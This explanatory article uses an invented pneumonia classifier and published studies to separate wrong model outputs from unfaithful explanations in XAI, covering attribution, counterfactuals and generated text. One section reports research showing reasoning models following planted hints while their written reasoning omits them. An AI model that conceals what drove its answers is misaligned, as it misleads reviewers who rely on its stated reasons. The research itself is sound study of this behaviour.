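# When an explanation defends a wrong model output: telling explanation failure from model error in human review

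## What can be wrong: the output, the explanation or both?

A radiologist is reviewing a chest X-ray that a model has classified. The screen shows the output, "pneumonia", above an explanation, "Lung opacity with fever, consistent with infection." The radiologist sees clear lungs and rejects the result, but the rejection doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have registered an opacity that isn't there, which the text reports accurately, or it may have responded to something else in the image, which the text fails to report. Rewriting the text fixes nothing if the fault lies in the model, and retraining the model may leave in place a text generator that will misdescribe the new model too.

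Classifiers of this kind learn from labelled examples, and the larger ones have too many internal parameters for anyone to read off a reason. The chest X-ray network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 parameters. Explainable AI (XAI) therefore supplies explanation methods, which produce reasons for a model's output, usually after the model has given it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the concern with explaining outputs back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with its own explanation component. They also point out that many current methods run as a second algorithm beside the model. A hospital that uses such a method has two systems, and either can fail while the other works.

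Martens and colleagues list several purposes for explanations, including persuading people to accept a system and exposing its faulty reasoning. These purposes are compatible when the model is right, but when it is wrong, an explanation that persuades people to accept the system does harm.

A model error is an output that is wrong about the case, whatever explanation comes with it. An explanation failure is an explanation that misrepresents what caused the model's output, or that its reader cannot use.

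### A small model and two patients

An invented model, small enough to check by hand, makes it possible to know exactly what drove an output. It takes three facts about a patient, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = −1 + 2 × portable scanner + 1.5 × lung opacity + 0.2 × fever

The output is "pneumonia" if the score is above 0. A portable scanner is one that staff wheel to the bedside. A lung opacity is a pale patch on the X-ray where something other than air fills part of the lung.

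Neither patient has pneumonia, so the model's output is wrong for both. Patient A had a portable scan and has a fever but no opacity. A's score is −1 + 2 + 0.2 = 1.2. Patient B had a scan on a fixed machine and has a fever and an opacity caused by heart failure, which can push fluid into the lungs. B's score is −1 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The inputs have only eight possible combinations, which together cover the model's whole behaviour. The model outputs "pneumonia" for every patient with a portable scan, whatever the film looks like. For a fixed scan, it outputs "pneumonia" if the film shows an opacity and not otherwise. Fever changes the score slightly but never changes the output.

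Patient A's output comes from a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the question. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies this idea to pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around the lung. It instructs an automated auditor to treat a feature as spurious if it is not itself evidence of the disease but correlates with the label because of how, where or on whom staff took the images. Examples include chest drains, ECG electrodes, burned-in text and portable acquisition. Every patient with a pneumothorax in that study's training data already had a drain, so a classifier could do well by detecting the treatment.

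The portable scanner is a realistic cue because hospitals use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent use as an example might suggest. Zech and colleagues wrote that a pneumonia network "could potentially learn" to assign portable images a higher probability of disease, but they did not report this as a finding.

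Patient B's output is based on evidence a doctor would take seriously, and doctors have made much the same mistake without an AI model. *Right Upper Lobe Pulmonary Edema Associated With Severe Mitral Regurgitation Mimicking Pneumonia* (Dhakal, Adhikari et al., 2026) describes a 48-year-old man with an occasional low-grade fever and an opacity in the upper right lung. His doctors gave him several courses of antibiotics for presumed pneumonia. He had a severely leaking heart valve, and three months after surgery the opacity was gone. Dhakal and colleagues consider the cardiac cause supported but not proven, partly because there are no early follow-up images.

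Research on text classifiers has found a roughly similar division among errors. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model found the passage that human annotators had marked as the evidence. On the HealthFC and Evidence Inference datasets, most errors occurred when the model recovered that passage poorly. On MultiRC and WikiAttack, the model more often found the right passage but still drew the wrong conclusion, which is close to what happens with patient B.

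### What an explanation looks like

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the output. For patient A, the shares are 2 for the scanner and 0.2 for the fever. With an image model, software can draw the shares in colour over the picture. This overlay is called a saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. With a fixed scanner, patient A would have scored −0.8 and the output would have been "no pneumonia". In an example from Martens and colleagues, a loan applicant reads that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been above $3,000.

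A natural-language explanation gives reasons in text written by a model. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on explanations from radiologists' reports, so its sentences sound like a radiologist's. They also gave it the classifier's predicted label as an input.

### Three standards that come apart

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drove the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the person who reads it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two and criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating them. A third property, factual correctness, is whether the explanation's content is true of the case, regardless of whether it drove the model. Kayser and colleagues call this "explanation correctness", which can be confusing because other papers use "correctness"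 to mean faithfulness.

For patient A, the explanation "portable scanner" is faithful and true, but no doctor would find it a convincing reason to diagnose pneumonia. "Lung opacity" is convincing but false for this patient, and it did not affect the score. "Fever" is true and mildly convincing but hardly faithful, because the output would have been the same without it.

For patient B, the explanation "lung opacity" is good on every count: the opacity drove the score, it is visible on the film, and a doctor would find it plausible. The output is still wrong. If a text generator adds a cause and writes "lung opacity due to infection", the explanation becomes false too, and the model has no input that could distinguish infection from heart failure.

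A true and convincing explanation can still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that a model answering questions about images may reach its conclusion in a different way from the one the explanation describes. Plausibility also doesn't show whether the output is correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation was faithful.

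Jacovi and Goldberg think that even a careful reader cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, since highlighted commas look like nonsense and would put them on guard. Yet every highlight would be a false claim about what drove the model. An explanation can therefore help a reviewer and still be unfaithful, so better decisions in a study do not show that the explanations were faithful.

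The gap matters most where the explanation is fluent text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train large language models makes the models' explanations of their own outputs more plausible at the expense of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can obscure spurious correlations. For example, the line about an opacity that patient A does not have would obscure the model's reliance on the scanner.

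### Right and wrong outputs, faithful and unfaithful explanations

An output can be correct or incorrect, and its explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, which gives four combinations. The table uses "lung opacity" as the displayed explanation wherever possible, to show how little a reviewer can learn from the wording about which combination they are seeing.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
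|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | A patient has the same inputs as B but does have pneumonia. Explanation: "lung opacity". The reviewer sees a good reason for a true output and accepts both. | A patient with pneumonia has a fever, an opacity and a portable scan, and scores 2.7. Explanation: "lung opacity", with no mention of the scanner, the largest contribution. The reviewer sees a good reason for a true output and accepts both. |
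| **Wrong output** | Patient B. Explanation: "lung opacity". The reviewer sees a good reason and may accept a false output. Patient A. Explanation: "portable scanner". The reviewer sees an irrelevant reason and objects. | Patient A. Explanation: "lung opacity". A reviewer who checks the film finds no opacity and objects. One who does not check sees an ordinary case of pneumonia. |

The same two words appear in all four cells, so a reviewer who has only those words cannot tell which cell a case belongs in. Checking the film helps with patient A, but it does not reveal that the explanation omitted the scanner for the patient who does have pneumonia, because that explanation is true and the output is correct. That cell is the easiest to overlook because nobody objects, and the model continues to use the scanner.

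Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation of a large network is an approximation and loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks or even single inputs. The degree can also differ between right and wrong outputs. Researchers who study language models sometimes isolate a "circuit", a small part of the network that is supposed to account for a behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits it tested reproduced the model's correct answers substantially better than its particular wrong ones. The result covers a limited set of benchmarks, and a circuit is very different from the note a radiologist sees on screen. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method with a good record on correct outputs will be equally faithful on errors.

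Kayser and colleagues instead classify cases by whether the output is right and how factually correct the explanation is. They had three radiologists rate how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a seven-point scale, and split the ratings at the middle. A wrong output is "revealing" if its explanation is rated low and "misleading" if it is rated high. A right output is "confusing" with a low-rated explanation and "convincing" with a high-rated one. In one revealing case, the model wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and the poor explanation helped clinicians notice the error. In a misleading case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, and its explanation was rated high.

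This grid suits the study's question of how explanations affect clinicians' accuracy, but it can't show whether the fault lies in the model, the explanation method or both. "Lung opacity" for patient B would count as misleading, although the explanation method worked correctly and the error is entirely the model's.

### Two complaints in the same words

Suppose a doctor reads "portable scanner" beside patient A's output and complains that the explanation is wrong. The doctor is right if the complaint is that the model's reason is bad, since a portable scanner is no evidence of pneumonia. But if the doctor means that the explanation misreports the model, the complaint is mistaken, because the scanner did drive the score. If the screen had shown "lung opacity" instead, the explanation would have misreported the model, and the doctor would have learned nothing about the scanner.

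Martens and colleagues describe a related confusion in lending. An applicant who asks why the system denied credit is asking about the model, while one who asks "why am I not credit-worthy" is asking about the world. An answer to one question can look like a bad answer to the other, and they remark that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart. Their example of an unfaithful explanation is one that cites employment stability, which may well affect whether somebody can repay a loan but which the model does not use.

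Neither reading of the complaint holds for patient B. The explanation describes the model accurately, and an opacity is a reasonable ground for suspecting pneumonia. The doctor disputes the output because of information about B's heart that the model didn't have.

Evaluators face the same ambiguity when they grade explanations against the reasons an expert would give. A faithful explanation of a bad model will score poorly, because no expert would cite the scanner. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using expert-provided answers to evaluate faithfulness, because it should be possible to interpret incorrect predictions in the same way as correct ones. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

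### One wrong output or a biased model

A single misclassification does not necessarily indicate a wider problem, because even a model that is right nine times in ten makes some errors. A biased model errs systematically, for some group of patients or when some cue is present. The invented model is biased because its formula gives a false output for every patient who has a portable scan and no pneumonia. A reviewer who couldn't see the formula would not be able to detect this from patient A's case alone, and would have to compare many portable scans with many fixed ones.

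Patient B's case is less clear. The model has no input for heart disease, so it will repeat the error for other patients whose opacity comes from the heart. Whether that is bias or the ordinary error rate of a reasonable rule depends on how often it happens and how much worse those patients fare than others, which a reviewer also can't determine from one output.

Zech and colleagues showed that a model can have a systematic fault and still get good test results. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

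When pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and NIH, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, a site not used in its training. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The model had apparently learned to use the hospital as a stand-in for the disease. This was easy to do, because a separate network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time for both sites. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too wide for that to explain.

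More recent models have the same problem. *RoentMod* (2025) introduced a tool that edits a disease into a clean chest X-ray, and compared several models' outputs before and after the edit. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predicted probability of the others. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs and pneumonia can look alike on film. But adding fluid also changed the predicted probability of a hernia, which is harder to justify.

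### A typology of explanation failures

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the scattered literature on bad explanations and sorted the failures by where they arise. In their view, an explanation succeeds only if the model's prediction is accurate, the method's explanation is faithful and relevant, and the user understands it. If any of these conditions is not met, they call the result an explanation failure.

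System-specific failures come from the software, such as misleading or contradictory explanations. An explanation is misleading if the model's prediction is inaccurate or the explanation method is unfaithful. Explanations are contradictory if parts of one explanation conflict, if similar cases get different explanations, or if two methods give conflicting explanations of the same case.

User-specific failures arise when a person reads an explanation, even though the software works. The format may not fit the reader's need. Doctors in one design workshop, for example, wanted alternative hypotheses but got lists of important features. The content may clash with what an expert knows, in which case Bove and colleagues call the explanation counterintuitive. A cognitive bias, such as the tendency to find longer explanations more plausible, may also distort the person's interpretation.

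This helps separate complaints that sound alike. If two runs of an attribution method give patient B's opacity different shares, the software needs attention. If a doctor takes the share of 1.5 for a probability, the display or the doctors' training needs attention. A designer who knows only that "users were confused" cannot tell which of these to fix.

The typology helps much less with model error. Bove and colleagues list inaccurate predictions once, as a kind of misleading explanation, under the same heading as unfaithful methods. They then assume accurate predictions and faithful explanations for the rest of their analysis. By their definition, "portable scanner" is a misleading explanation for patient A because the output is wrong, even though it is the available explanation most likely to lead a doctor to the fault. Martens and colleagues similarly name seven root causes of bad explanations,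 from unfaithfulness to cherry-picking, but do not include a wrong model.

The assumption that the model works causes the most problems in the category of counterintuitive explanations. If the model is right, a clash with expert knowledge is an obstacle, and it makes sense to bring the explanation closer to what the expert expects. But for patient A, the expert is right and the model is wrong, and the same remedy would replace "portable scanner" with a reason the expert finds easier to accept. Bove and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that such clashes are not always failures and can help people repair the system.

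They also recommend checking faithfulness first, since developers can do it without involving users. That order is sensible, but Bove and colleagues treat methods that follow a fixed formula, such as those based on gradients, as faithful by design, while Jacovi and Goldberg insist on testing faithfulness even when a model is sold as inherently interpretable. Even a good faithfulness check tests only whether the explanation matches the model. For patient B, the explanation would pass, and someone would still have to examine the heart to find the error.

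## What does an explanation method do when the output is wrong?

An explanation method takes the model's output as given. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines such a method as a function that takes the input features and the prediction and returns an explanation. The definition does not include the true label. When software explains an incorrect output of "pneumonia" for patient A, it follows the same steps as it would for a patient who has pneumonia, and none of those steps checks whether the output is true.

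Developers' usual checks of explanation quality also leave out whether the model's output is correct. *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) presents a method that explains a numerical prediction by fitting a simple linear equation to similar cases. One of its quality measures is fidelity, meaning how close the equation's value is to the model's prediction. In one example, the model predicted 551 and the equation gave 557, a small difference whatever the true figure was. BELLA needs no access to the model, only a table of cases with a number attached to each, so it could equally well explain house prices from real estate records. Radulovic and colleagues admit that a method working from results alone can't be sure which features contributed, since the model might have produced its predictions at random. They infer a feature's influence from the fact that similar cases get similar predictions.

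### Feature attribution: the shares always add up

SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, uses game theory to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output. For a linear score like the invented model's, and with the features treated as independent, the calculation reduces to a product:

share = weight × (patient's value − average value)

The earlier shares of 2 and 0.2 for patient A came from comparing A with an imaginary patient whose inputs were all 0. This formula compares A with the average patient instead. Suppose that 25% of the hospital's patients have a portable scan, 40% have an opacity and 50% have a fever. The average inputs are then 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and the mean score is −1 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.2.

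| | Portable scanner | Lung opacity | Fever | Sum of shares | Score minus mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient A** | 2 × (1 − 0.25) = +1.5 | 1.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.6 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 |
| **Patient B** | 2 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.5 | 1.5 × (1 − 0.4) = +0.9 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |

The last two columns agree for every patient because the shares always add up to the patient's score minus the mean score. The shares don't depend on the diagnosis, so a patient with A's inputs who did have pneumonia would get the same three shares. The agreement shows that the software has divided up the whole score, and a doctor who takes it as a sign that the score is right has misread it.

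The shares also depend on the comparison group. In an intensive care unit where every scan is portable, the average for the scanner is 1, so patient A's share for the scanner is 2 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though A's output would be "no pneumonia" without it. With the other averages unchanged, the mean score is 1.7 and A's shares are 0, −0.6 and +0.1, which sum to 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5. These shares correctly explain why A's score differs from the average on the unit, but a doctor who wants to know why the model's output was "pneumonia" needs a different comparison group.

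LIME, another widely used method, creates artificial cases by altering the features of the real case, runs the model on them and fits a linear equation to its outputs. No doctor has diagnosed the artificial cases, so all their labels come from the model being explained.

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) describes a related method, CLEAR, which reports how far its equation's estimates differ from the model's outputs. In the paper's example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised the network's figure to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation had estimated 0.61. CLEAR reports the difference of 0.04 as its error, which doesn't depend on the person's actual income.

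### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the output

Many counterfactual methods descend from one that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, call it Min-Edit. It searches for an edited input I′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

(b(I′) − p)² + λ × |I − I′|

Here I is the original input, b(I′) is the probability the model gives to the target output after the edit, p is the target probability, and |I − I′| is the total size of the changes. The first term rewards an edit that reaches the target output, the second penalises large edits, and λ sets the balance between them.

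For patient A, let the target be "no pneumonia" with p = 1, and let λ be 0.1. The logistic function turns the model's score into a probability and maps a score of 0 to 0.5.

| Edit to patient A | New score | Probability of "no pneumonia" | Sum to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| No fever | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Fixed scanner | −0.8 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Fixed scanner and no fever | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

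The search returns the fixed scanner. For patient B, it returns removing the opacity, which lowers the score from 0.7 to −0.8. Both answers are true of the model, but they are odd answers for a doctor who wants to know why the output is wrong. Neither patient has pneumonia, so "no pneumonia" is already correct for both. The method keeps the model the same and changes the patient until the output is right.

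Developers often add constraints, for example to stop the software from advising a loan applicant to become younger, but a constraint can hide the cause of an error. If a designer rules out changes to the scanner because patients can't choose it, the lowest score patient A can reach is 1.0, and no counterfactual exists.

White and d'Avila Garcez object that a counterfactual on its own is a shallow explanation even of the model. It leaves out how much each cause matters, how the causes interact, and sometimes other causes altogether. In their example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a man who earns $32,000, and the software reports that $35,000 would have been enough. He can't tell from this whether $34,000 plus an MBA would also have worked. Likewise, patient A's doctor can't tell from "fixed scanner" that an opacity would have brought the output back to "pneumonia". They want every counterfactual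 to come with an equation that relates the inputs to the prediction. That would meet their objection, but the invented model's formula is already a complete and exact equation of this kind, and no one could work out from it that patient A doesn't have pneumonia.

Delaney and colleagues investigated how people who know the right answer explain a model's mistakes. The researchers trained a network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. It reached 98.93% accuracy on the test images, and they drew 50 of its 107 errors at random. They trained a second network on quick sketches of five kinds of object from Google's QuickDraw collection, and took 30 of its 447 errors.

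Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five edited the sketches in a pilot. A program showed them each image with the wrong label and the right one, and they drew or erased pixels to help the network label it correctly. Half of the digit group were told to make the smallest changes they could. Four algorithms, including Min-Edit, produced counterfactuals for the same images.

The students made larger changes to the digits than three of the four algorithms did, and so did even those students told to change as little as possible. The fourth algorithm, Revise, rebuilds the image with a generative model, and its edits were about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure of distance. The researchers compared each algorithm's image with the average of the students' images. Averaging can only shrink the distance from the original, so it can't explain why the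 students' edits were larger.

The students' edits also changed parts of the image that people can name. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, the students added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways that the eye can't detect. On the digits, the network's average confidence in the intended class was 0.94 for the students' edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms'.

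Delaney and colleagues treat the students' edits as the ground truth for a plausible explanation, which is a reasonable test of plausibility but not of faithfulness. The students knew the correct label and drew on their knowledge of what a 5 or a helicopter looks like. The rotor blades they added show what the sketch lacked as a picture of a helicopter. A scatter of altered pixels looks like a poor explanation, but it may show more accurately how small a change is enough to alter the network's output. The sketch results also come from only five people.

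### Text written to fit a label

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes several ways of producing natural-language explanations. In the predict-then-explain design, a model predicts an answer from the input, and a text generator then writes an explanation from the input and that answer. Kayser and colleagues' radiology generator uses this design.

Such a generator learns from examples of reasons people have written for a label. In radiologists' reports, the sentences that go with pneumonia are mostly about opacities. If the generator receives the label "pneumonia" along with patient A's film, its training makes it more likely to write about an opacity, and the film may or may not be enough to counteract that. Its task is to write what a radiologist would write in support of the label, and rejecting the label isn't part of that task, so it tends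 to defend a wrong label as well as it can.

Language models can write explanations for more than one label of the same item. *EVADE* (2025) uses this to look for errors in datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Language models generate explanations for the possible labels, and a separate step checks whether the explanations are valid. Llama-8B, one of the models, produced about twice as many explanations per label as human annotators. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence for a label, because a model may be able to write one just as easily for a rival label.

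Other designs remove the explanation's direct dependence on the label. In an explain-then-predict system, the model writes the explanation first and infers the answer from it. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, have a model produce a reasoning sequence and then derive both the answer and the explanation from it, without either depending on the other. They report close agreement between answers and explanations, partly because the models often copied intermediate decisions from the reasoning into both. This makes the explanations more faithful, but if the reasoning contains a false step, such as "the film shows an opacity", the model can copy it into both the answer and the explanation, and their agreement then makes the error look better supported than it is.

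### Written reasoning that omits the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. This reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer, although it looks like the working behind the answer because it comes first. *Thought Branches* (2025) summarises a 2023 finding by Turpin, Michael and colleagues that a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question shifts a model's answers even if the model's reasoning never mentions the hint.

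Researchers have since made this into a common test, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes. The tester adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model changes its answer to A, its reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't. Since a model's answers can vary by chance, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) collects four independent answers without the hint before deciding whether the hint had any influence.

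*Lie to Me* (2026) applied a test of this kind to 12 reasoning models. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases (69.7%) where it had influenced the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The study also cites much lower figures from 2025, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. But *Lie to Me* itself reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so much of the difference must come from the choice of hints, questions and judge, or from the version of the model, rather than from rapid progress. Even within the study, judging the same models a second way moved one score from 84.9% to 94.7% and another from 81.0% to 71.9%.

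A reviewer's ability to detect an influence on the answer also depends on which text they can see. Reasoning models produce a long private working text and a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined both in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model. The hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in another 11.8%, so a reader who saw only the answer would have missed the influence about two times in three. The study searched the working text for keywords, which is a generous standard because a text can mention a hint without admitting its effect. *Did the Model Use That?* found such mentions in about 13% of a sample of answers whose statement of influences named nothing. These answers mentioned the user's suggestion, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)", without telling the user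 that the answer followed it.

Clinical files often contain text that could act like the artificial hints used in tests. A referring doctor might write "probable pneumonia" on patient A's request form, and a language model might follow the note but cite the fever in its explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests that such cases could be harder to spot than the standard test implies. All 15 open-weight models it studied were more likely to use a cue without acknowledging it when the cue arrived in the output of a software tool. Implicit cues also made this more likely in 28 of 30 comparisons. The exact rates depended on the automated judge, though a second judge reproduced the main trends.

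The medical results are mixed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three closed-source models on medical questions. Hints towards a wrong answer substantially reduced their accuracy, and two of the three almost never acknowledged the hints. But the models did not show the bias towards answers in a particular position that Turpin and colleagues reported, perhaps because newer models are more robust or because the questions were easier.

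*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in clinical decision support, correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found the reverse for circuits. Given these conflicting results, a reviewer can't assume that the faithfulness of the reasoning shows whether the answer is right.

Researchers disagree about how much an omitted hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* raises the possibility that the hint biases the reasoning slightly at each step, so the written steps would really lead to the answer even though they omit the source of the bias. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a more damaging possibility, in which a direct route from the prompt to the answer bypasses the written reasoning altogether. The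 distinction matters to a developer who wants to repair the model, but it doesn't help the doctor reading patient A's file, because in both cases the text omits the note that influenced the answer.

### No new information about the diagnosis

Attributions, counterfactuals and generated text share a limit, however well they are built. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize it in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* using three functions. The task boundary, f, gives the true label for each input. The model boundary, g, gives the model's output. Model error, z, is 1 where f and g differ and 0 where they agree. For patients A and B, g gives "pneumonia" and f gives "no pneumonia", so z is 1.

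A method derives its explanation from the model, g. Once a person has the input and the model, the explanation adds nothing about the true label, f, and so nothing about the model's error, z. Chen and colleagues prove from this that an explanation can help a person work out the model's output if they can't see it. They also prove that once the person sees the output, the explanation can't improve their understanding of the true label or the model's error beyond what the output already provides, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

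They illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort texts by topic. The software highlights "basketball" and the model's output is "sports". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with that category, but can't judge whether the association is right.

The second result assumes that the model's output is the best prediction the model can make. In practice a display may include more than the output, such as the score. Patient B's score of 0.7 is closer to the threshold than the 2.7 of the pneumonia patient with all three features. That is a warning only if predictions with scores near the threshold are wrong more often. To find out, someone has to compare scores with confirmed diagnoses, which come from outside the model.

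Chen and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that let a person use an explanation to detect an error. The first is knowledge of relevance. A doctor knows that a scanner is no evidence of pneumonia, so "scanner +1.5" gives the doctor a reason to doubt the output for patient A. The second is knowledge of mechanism, or how a feature should affect the answer. A doctor would object if an opacity counted against pneumonia. Neither kind helps with patient B, because an opacity is relevant and the model uses it in the right direction.

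Such knowledge can also mislead. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as important. They first cite it as a feature people would recognise as irrelevant, which would count against the prediction. Later they suggest people could learn from it, because writers of fake reviews tend to give fewer specific details about a place. Both readings are reasonable and fit the same highlighted word, so choosing between them requires evidence about reviews.

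The researchers also had 242 people predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw a prediction and a highlighted feature, both made up by the researchers. The 106 participants who saw the features labeled only as "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the prediction 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names. Hiding the names prevented people from using what they knew about the case as well as from judging the explanation, so this gap doesn't isolate the explanation's effect.

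In a second comparison, the researchers looked at the 70 participants who believed, as expected, that education matters more than age and that both raise income. With the same profiles and predictions, these participants agreed 90.71% of the time when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 83.57% when it didn't. This shows that people compare explanations with what they already believe. The researchers measured agreement, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether making that comparison helps people be right more often.

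As one remedy, Chen and colleagues propose putting information about the truth into the explanation. A display could add, for example, that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is important. For patient A, it could give the share of correct outputs among portable scans without an opacity, which would be very informative in the invented model. This figure is useful because it comes from patients with confirmed diagnoses, and no method can compute it from A's film and the model alone.

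### What an explanation can still do

Guo and colleagues reach a similar result through decision theory, in which the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the best available decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of features goes with each true state, and who uses that knowledge perfectly. If R is the expected payoff of this person's decisions, then:

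R(features, output, explanation) = R(features, output)

The explanation is a function of the features and the output, so anyone who has both can work it out and learns nothing new from being given it. If the features include everything the model uses, the ideal decision-maker doesn't need the output either, because they can do at least as well without it.

Doctors aren't ideal decision-makers, and Guo and colleagues accept that explanations may help people who have limited time or skill. They describe one kind of person who gets only an imprecise version of the evidence, and another who has the evidence but fails to choose the best action. A radiologist near the end of a long shift might not notice that patient A's scan was portable, although the file records it. The explanation "Scanner +1.5" would add no new information, but it would draw the radiologist's attention to that fact and save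 them from searching the file for it.

Guo and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's value in three ways. The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain by using the case's features perfectly, compared with knowing only how common each state is. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people don't already achieve unaided. The behavioural value is the change in people's results when they receive the explanation.

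One medical demonstration used chest X-rays to decide whether to order an invasive test for heart dysfunction, with blood tests as the ground truth. Using the features perfectly would have raised the expected payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. On their own, four types of explanation, including LIME and SHAP, contained much less of the information needed for that gain. Even an ideal user of the best one would have had to go back to the patient's data for the rest.

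Guo and colleagues also re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the model's reasons. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues had calculated that explanations could add little to what people already knew for this task.

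The objection doesn't apply to a person who knows nothing about how features, outputs and true states are related. That person, like Chen and colleagues' alien, would need to be told how likely the output is to be correct. The objection also doesn't apply to facts that are in neither the model nor the explanation. Guo and colleagues allow for these by separating the features the model receives from those that only the human has, such as what a clinician observes at the bedside. Patient B's heart failure is a feature of the second kind, and even a radiologist with unlimited time couldn't infer it from "lung opacity +0.9".

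## Does the explanation of a faulty model reveal the fault?

A doctor who reads "portable scanner" beside patient A's output can spot the model's fault, but only if the explanation method shows those words. Researchers can't easily check whether a method does this on a real model, because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered faults in models with high accuracy, but we can't tell from these successes how many faults the audits missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and check whether the explanations reveal it.

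### Faults in the data, the model and the input

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults into three classes by where they arise. Data contamination is a defect in the training set, such as wrong labels or a spurious cue. Model contamination affects the network's parameters, as when a software bug resets some of them to random values. Test-time contamination occurs when the model receives a kind of input its training didn't cover. The researchers planted examples of each and compared the saliency maps of up to 15 attribution methods.

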